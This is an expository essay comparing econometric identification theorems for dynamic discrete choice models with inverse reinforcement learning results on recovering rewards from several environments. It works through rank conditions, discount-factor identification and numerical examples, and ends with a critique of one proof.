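Suppose the state consists of x, which affects utility, and z, which doesn't, and that z never changes for a given agent. Then z is just a label for the agent's environment, because each value of z has its own transition matrices for x. The exclusion restriction, that z doesn't enter utility, is the assumption that agents in all these environments share a reward.

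The algebra also covers an excluded variable that does change. For each action, the identity that links utilities to choice probabilities is

u_a = ln p_a + (I − βQ_a)V,

with one row for each combination of x and z. Let M be the matrix that subtracts the entry for one value of z from the entry for another at the same x. Since u_a doesn't vary with z, Mu_a is zero, and

M(I − βQ_a)V = −M ln p_a for every action a.

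If the analyst knows β, these are linear equations in V. When x takes n_x values and z takes n_z, V has n_x n_z entries. Adding a constant to V doesn't change the left side, because I − βQ_a turns a constant column into another constant column, which M turns into zeros. So the matrices M(I − βQ_a), stacked over all actions, have rank at most n_x n_z − 1. If they reach that rank, the choices determine V up to a constant, and the identity gives the utilities up to a constant.

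A lower rank is never enough, because some w that varies across states would then satisfy M(I − βQ_a)w = 0 for every action, so (I − βQ_a)w would depend only on x. The analyst could add (I − βQ_a)w to the utility of each action a without changing any choice or violating the exclusion restriction. These added terms could not all equal the same constant across states and actions, because w would then be constant too.

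Now let z be permanent and take two values. Q_a then consists of the two environments' transition matrices on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the rows for action a are

[I − βQ1_a, −(I − βQ2_a)].

This is the block in Theorem 3 of Rolland and colleagues, apart from a sign that doesn't affect the rank. The required rank is 2n_x − 1, which matches their 2n − 1 because they count only x as the state.

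With three permanent values, M compares environment 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, while Corollary 4 compares 1 with 2 and 1 with 3. Adding M's first comparison to its second turns its rows into those of Corollary 4, and both conditions require a rank of 3n − 1. If the discount factor also differs between environments, the analyst only has to use the right β in each row.

### Checking this against Chou's proposition

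Chou's Proposition 3, for a stationary model with two actions, uses a matrix that looks different. It stacks βM(Q_a − Q_K), which comes from the log odds, on M(I − βQ_K), which comes from the excess surplus. But

M(I − βQ_a) = M(I − βQ_K) − βM(Q_a − Q_K),

so subtracting one of Chou's blocks from the other gives the rows for action a, and his second block already contains the rows for K. Row operations like this don't change the rank. Chou requires a rank one less than the number of states, which is n_x n_z − 1 here, so the conditions agree.

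Environments A and B of the two-state example give a numerical check. Let K be staying, a be moving and β = 0.5, and list the unknowns as V(1) and V(2) in A, then V(1) and V(2) in B. For state 1, Chou's two rows are

(−0.5, 0.5, 0.25, −0.25) and (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0).

The rows for staying and moving in the other form are

(0.5, 0, −0.5, 0) and (1, −0.5, −0.75, 0.25).

The last row is Chou's second row minus his first. With the rows for state 2 added, both matrices have rank 3, one less than the number of combinations of state and environment, which is four.

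In Chou's nonstationary model, a permanent z leaves one extra constant undetermined for each additional group, because the analyst can't tell from the choices which group is better off. The stationary model determines these constants because V is the same function this period and next. Raising V by c for one group would mean raising that group's utility by (1 − β)c, and the groups share a utility function. In the example, the analyst can work out that an agent in state 1 is better off in A than in B by 0.20, and that an agent in state 2 is better off in B than in A by 0.13. An unusual shock sometimes makes the agent try to leave state 2, and in B half of those attempts fail.

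### When the agent expects its environment to change

Rolland and colleagues suggest that their results would apply to a single expert whose environment varies over time. Whether they do depends on what the expert expects. Theorem 3 assumes that each environment is permanent, so it fits an expert who never anticipates a change. If the expert knows that the environment may change, Q_a has nonzero entries outside the diagonal blocks, and the analyst has to include them.

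For example, suppose a coin toss decides each period whether the agent will be in A or B next. The agent still has β = 0.5, and state 2 is still worth one unit more than state 1. Its log odds of moving from state 1 are now 4/7 in A and 2/7 in B, instead of 1/2 and 1/3. An analyst who treats the environments as permanent will conclude that state 2 is better by 1.43 when the agent stays and by 2 when it moves. The one testable restriction in this example still holds, so the analyst can't detect the mistake from the data.

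With the full transition matrices, the rank is again 3 and the analyst recovers the true utilities. Chou's proposition already allows for this because his excluded variable may evolve, so the econometric theorem is more general in this respect.

### Time and actions as labels

M only has to subtract two equations that contain the same utility, so other things can take the place of z. Chou notes that if utility stays constant while the transitions change, "time itself is an excluded variable".

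Cao and colleagues have a result of this kind for an agent with a known last period. The reward and the transitions are the same in every period, and the analyst knows what the agent receives at the end. The agent's behaviour still changes, because the end gets closer. Kim and colleagues studied the problem for deterministic transitions in 2021, and Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random ones.

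Their condition compares the plans an agent could follow from a given starting state. For each sequence of actions, they add up the discounted time the agent can expect to spend in each of the n states, which gives a row of numbers. If the agent can be in any state at some common date, the choices identify the reward up to a constant exactly when these rows have rank n.

With deterministic transitions, some finite horizon is long enough if the agent can get from any state to any other and the lengths of its round trips have no common factor greater than 1. A chequerboard piece that must move to a square of the other colour each turn fails this test, since all its round trips have even length. If the agent can stay where it starts and reach every other state within d steps, a horizon of d + 1 periods is enough.

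In environment A, d is 1, so two periods should be enough. An agent that starts in state 1 and stays spends 1.5 discounted periods there and none in state 2. If it moves, it spends 1 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2. The rows (1.5, 0) and (1, 0.5) are linearly independent, as the condition requires. The economists' condition for an agent's last two periods also holds, because Q_a − Q_K has rank n − 1 = 1. The two conditions can differ in larger problems, because Cao and colleagues use only histories that begin in one state.

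The action can also be the label. Cao and colleagues use it this way when they identify a reward that depends only on the state from one agent's log odds. In Abbring and Daljord's terms, the analyst equates the utilities of different actions in every state.

Like other exclusion restrictions, this one is testable. Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues shows that a reward of this form exists only if the log-odds equations have a common solution. If they don't, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution, which gives a reward that depends on the action as little as possible in a certain sense.

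### Predicting choices in a new environment

The results on prediction are also related. Suppose an analyst has observed the agent in environment 1 and wants to predict its choices in environment 3. Norets and Tang's 2014 condition for two actions implies that the prediction is right for every possible reference utility only if the matrix

A_a = (I − βQ_a)(I − βQ_K)⁻¹

is the same in both environments.

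Theorem 11 of Rolland and colleagues assumes two observed environments, but its reasoning also works with one. There are n independent errors in the reward that fit environment 1, and the prediction is safe if they all also fit environment 3. The number of independent errors that fit both is 2n minus the rank of the matrix in Theorem 3, here built from environments 1 and 3. The prediction is therefore safe exactly when that rank is n.

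This is Norets and Tang's condition again. If every error fits both environments, then for each w1 there is a w3 such that

(I − β1Q1_a)w1 = (I − β3Q3_a)w3 for every action a.

The equation for K gives w3 = (I − β3Q3_K)⁻¹(I − β1Q1_K)w1. If we substitute this into the equation for another action a and require that equation to hold for every w1, A_a must be the same in both environments.

The rank of the two-environment matrix is always between n and 2n − 1. If the rank is n, the analyst can already predict the choices in the second environment, so observing them would add no information. If the rank is 2n − 1, observing them would reveal the whole reward. The matrix for A and B has rank 3, the maximum for two states, so utilities that fit the choices in A can give wrong predictions in B, as the normalised ones did.

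### Solving for the discount factor instead

The theorems about β don't match the machine-learning ones in the same way. The equations M(I − βQ_a)V = −M ln p_a contain the product of β and V. Chou points out that his version of the system is linear in the utilities and values if the analyst knows the discount factors, and linear in the discount factors if the analyst knows everything else. Rolland and colleagues assume β is known and solve for V, but economists who want to measure patience have to find β without knowing V.

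Whether V or β is the unknown changes what a rank condition can depend on. The coefficients on V are transition probabilities, whereas the coefficient on β is a difference in expected values, which the analyst has to compute from the choice probabilities.

| Result | Finds | Takes as known, besides transitions and shocks | Restriction | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnac and Thesmar, Proposition 4 (2002) | β | nothing more | Equal current values in two states | Dm is not zero |
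| Abbring and Daljord, Theorem 1 (2019) | β, up to isolated values | u_K | One equality between utilities | L and Dm are not both zero |
| Chou, Proposition 3 (2016) | u | β | z does not enter utility | βM(Q_a − Q_K) stacked on M(I − βQ_K) has rank n_x n_z − 1 |
| Cao and colleagues, Theorem 2 (2021) | u | β1, β2 | Same reward in two environments | The pair is value-distinguishing |
| Rolland and colleagues, Theorem 3 (2022) | u | β1, β2 | Same reward in two environments | The stacked rows [I − β1Q1_a, I − β2Q2_a] have rank 2n − 1 |
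| Cao and colleagues, Corollary 3 (2021) | u | β | Reward does not depend on the action | The stacked Q_a − Q_K have rank n − 1 |
| Cao and colleagues, Theorem 4 (2021) | u | β, reward at the end | Reward is the same in every period | Discounted times in each state have rank n |

Only the conditions in the first two rows use choice probabilities. Chou's condition for finding β in a nonstationary model uses them as well.

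An agent that gets the same utility from every action in every state chooses at random in every environment. If the environments differ enough to satisfy Theorem 3, an analyst can correctly conclude that the reward is constant. But every β fits these choices, because the agent has no reason to prefer one future to another. No condition on the transitions alone could rule this case out, so identifying β requires a further assumption.

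The restrictions also differ in strength. Abbring and Daljord need only one equality between utilities, but they fix the utility of the reference action, u_K, in all n states. Chou, like Rolland and colleagues, leaves u_K free but imposes many more equalities, one for each action at each x when there are two environments. An economist with a good natural experiment but no idea of u_K might prefer the second set of assumptions, while one who trusts only a single equality would need the first.

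### Using a second environment and an exclusion restriction together

The two-state example shows what each kind of information adds. Suppose the analyst has observed the agent in both A and B but doesn't know β, which is the same in both. Write d_A and d_B for V(2) − V(1) in the two environments. The utility of staying must be the same in A and B, which gives

(1 − β)(d_B − d_A) = 1/6.

The utility of moving must be the same too, which gives

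β(d_A − d_B/2) = 1/6.

For every β strictly between 0 and 1, these equations have one solution. Setting the utility of staying in state 1 to zero, the utilities are

u(1, stay) = 0

u(1, move) = 1/3 − 1/(6(1 − β))

u(2, stay) = 1/3 + 1/(3β)

u(2, move) = 1/(3β) + 1/(6(1 − β)).

All of these fit the choices in both environments, and in all of them state 2 is better than state 1 for both actions. The second environment therefore determines the ranking of the states even for an analyst who knows only that β lies between 0 and 1. It does not determine the size of the difference. At β = 0.1, staying in state 2 is worth 3.67 more than staying in state 1, because an agent that cares little about the future would respond this strongly only to a large reward.

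If we add the exclusion restriction that staying and moving give the same utility in state 1, then 1/3 = 1/(6(1 − β)), so β = 0.5 and the other utilities take their true values of 1.

Neither the exclusion restriction nor the second environment is enough alone. With the exclusion restriction but only environment A, the analyst learns that βd_A = 0.5, which any positive β can satisfy. Abbring and Daljord would also fix the utility of staying, but with the second environment the analyst doesn't need to guess it.

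The combination can also show that a restriction is false. If the analyst instead assumed that staying gives the same utility in both states, the equation would be 1/3 + 1/(3β) = 0, which has no positive solution for β.

Sometimes two environments identify β without any further restriction. In B, moves from both states succeed half the time, so the comparisons of moving with staying in the two states give the same equation. Suppose instead that moves from state 1 still succeed half the time but moves from state 2 always succeed. The log odds of moving from state 1 are then 0.295 in the new B, and those of moving from state 2 are −0.590. Together with the choices in A, they imply that

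β(d_B − d_A) = 0.090.

The utility of staying must still be the same in both environments, and this gives

(1 − β)(d_B − d_A) = 0.090.

The analyst can therefore conclude that β = 0.5 and recover all the utilities.

Rolland and colleagues don't use their equations this way, because they take the discount factors as known. But whenever their rank condition holds, some equations are left over, and these usually involve β. They are polynomials in β, so each may have several solutions, as in Abbring and Daljord's model. In the altered example, the answer also depends on a difference of only 0.090, so small errors in the choice probabilities could change it a lot.

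### What the two literatures cite

The machine-learning papers make little use of the econometric theorems. Cao and colleagues write that economists took up the problem in the 1970s, and cite Keeney and Raiffa (1976) on static decisions, Lucas (1976) on evaluating policy and Sargent (1978) on the demand for labour. They don't cite Rust's 1987 bus study, Hotz and Miller's 1993 inversion, or Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 paper.

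Rolland and colleagues come closer. Two of the five authors work at the Swiss Finance Institute, and the paper has a section on economics. That section is mostly about revealed preference, a theory that Paul Samuelson began in 1938 to infer what consumers want from what they buy. The paper cites Rust's bus study and Hotz and Miller as work on estimating models, but it doesn't cite Rust's 1994 chapter, Magnac and Thesmar, Chou, or Abbring and Daljord, which deal with identification.

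They describe the reward functions in economists' models as often "highly parameterized", and argue that inverse reinforcement learning can recover a separate reward for each state and action. The description fits much applied work, but economists had studied the more general problem for years. Magnac and Thesmar assumed no formula for utility in 2002, and neither did Chou in his study of married women's work.

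Chou's paper, in turn, cites no work on inverse reinforcement learning, although Ng and Russell had published algorithms for it in 2000. In 2016, the same year as Chou's paper, Amin and Singh proposed observing an agent in several environments.

By 2026, some researchers were working across both fields, among them Rawat, Rust and Kang.

### Rediscovery or new result

For a single environment, the machine-learning result is a rediscovery, because the freedom to choose V in Cao and colleagues' Theorem 1 is the same as the freedom to choose u_K in Magnac and Thesmar's Proposition 2. Abbring and Daljord trace the point that choices don't identify the discount factor to an even earlier source, a lemma in Rust's 1994 chapter.

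There is also a strong case for calling part of Theorem 3 a rediscovery. For two actions, a common discount factor and a permanent z, Chou's Proposition 3 already implies that a rank of 2n − 1 is enough, and he sketches the extension to more actions in a remark. Chou says he took the idea of writing identification as a linear system from earlier work on dynamic games, including a 2008 paper by Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler. Before Chou, Norets and Tang had also suggested comparing workers with the same utility function but different income risks.

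But Chou had no reason to take the further step of seeing that a permanent variable labels environments, because his examples are characteristics of people or machines within one data set, such as a husband's education or a bus's route. Machine-learning researchers were already using several environments in 2006, in a paper by Ratliff and colleagues that Cao and colleagues cite, but that paper aimed to imitate behaviour, not to find the true reward.

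Rolland and colleagues also prove results that Chou doesn't. They show that their condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so an analyst can know when to stop looking for a better estimator. Chou states only sufficiency, though the proof of necessity is short. Rolland and colleagues also have a result for agents with different discount factors, whereas Chou's propositions let β change over time but keep it the same for everyone at a given date. Their test for safe predictions from several environments goes beyond Norets and Tang's comparison of one environment with another.

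Chou's theorems cover other problems that the machine-learning papers leave out, including utilities that change from year to year and surveys that end while the agent is still making choices. He also tries to allow for people with different tastes, which would be useful for comparing environments that people choose for themselves. He gives each person a permanent private liking for one action, and this liking may be correlated with the state.

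However, the derivation wrongly assumes that a stronger liking changes the value of every state by the same amount. A person benefits from liking an action only when they take it, and they take it more often in some states than in others. In the last period, for instance, the value of a state is ln(exp(u(s,a) + η) + exp u(s,K)), where η is the private liking. The effect of η on this value depends on the state, so it doesn't cancel as the proof requires. So neither method can rely on this argument when people with different tastes end up in different environments.
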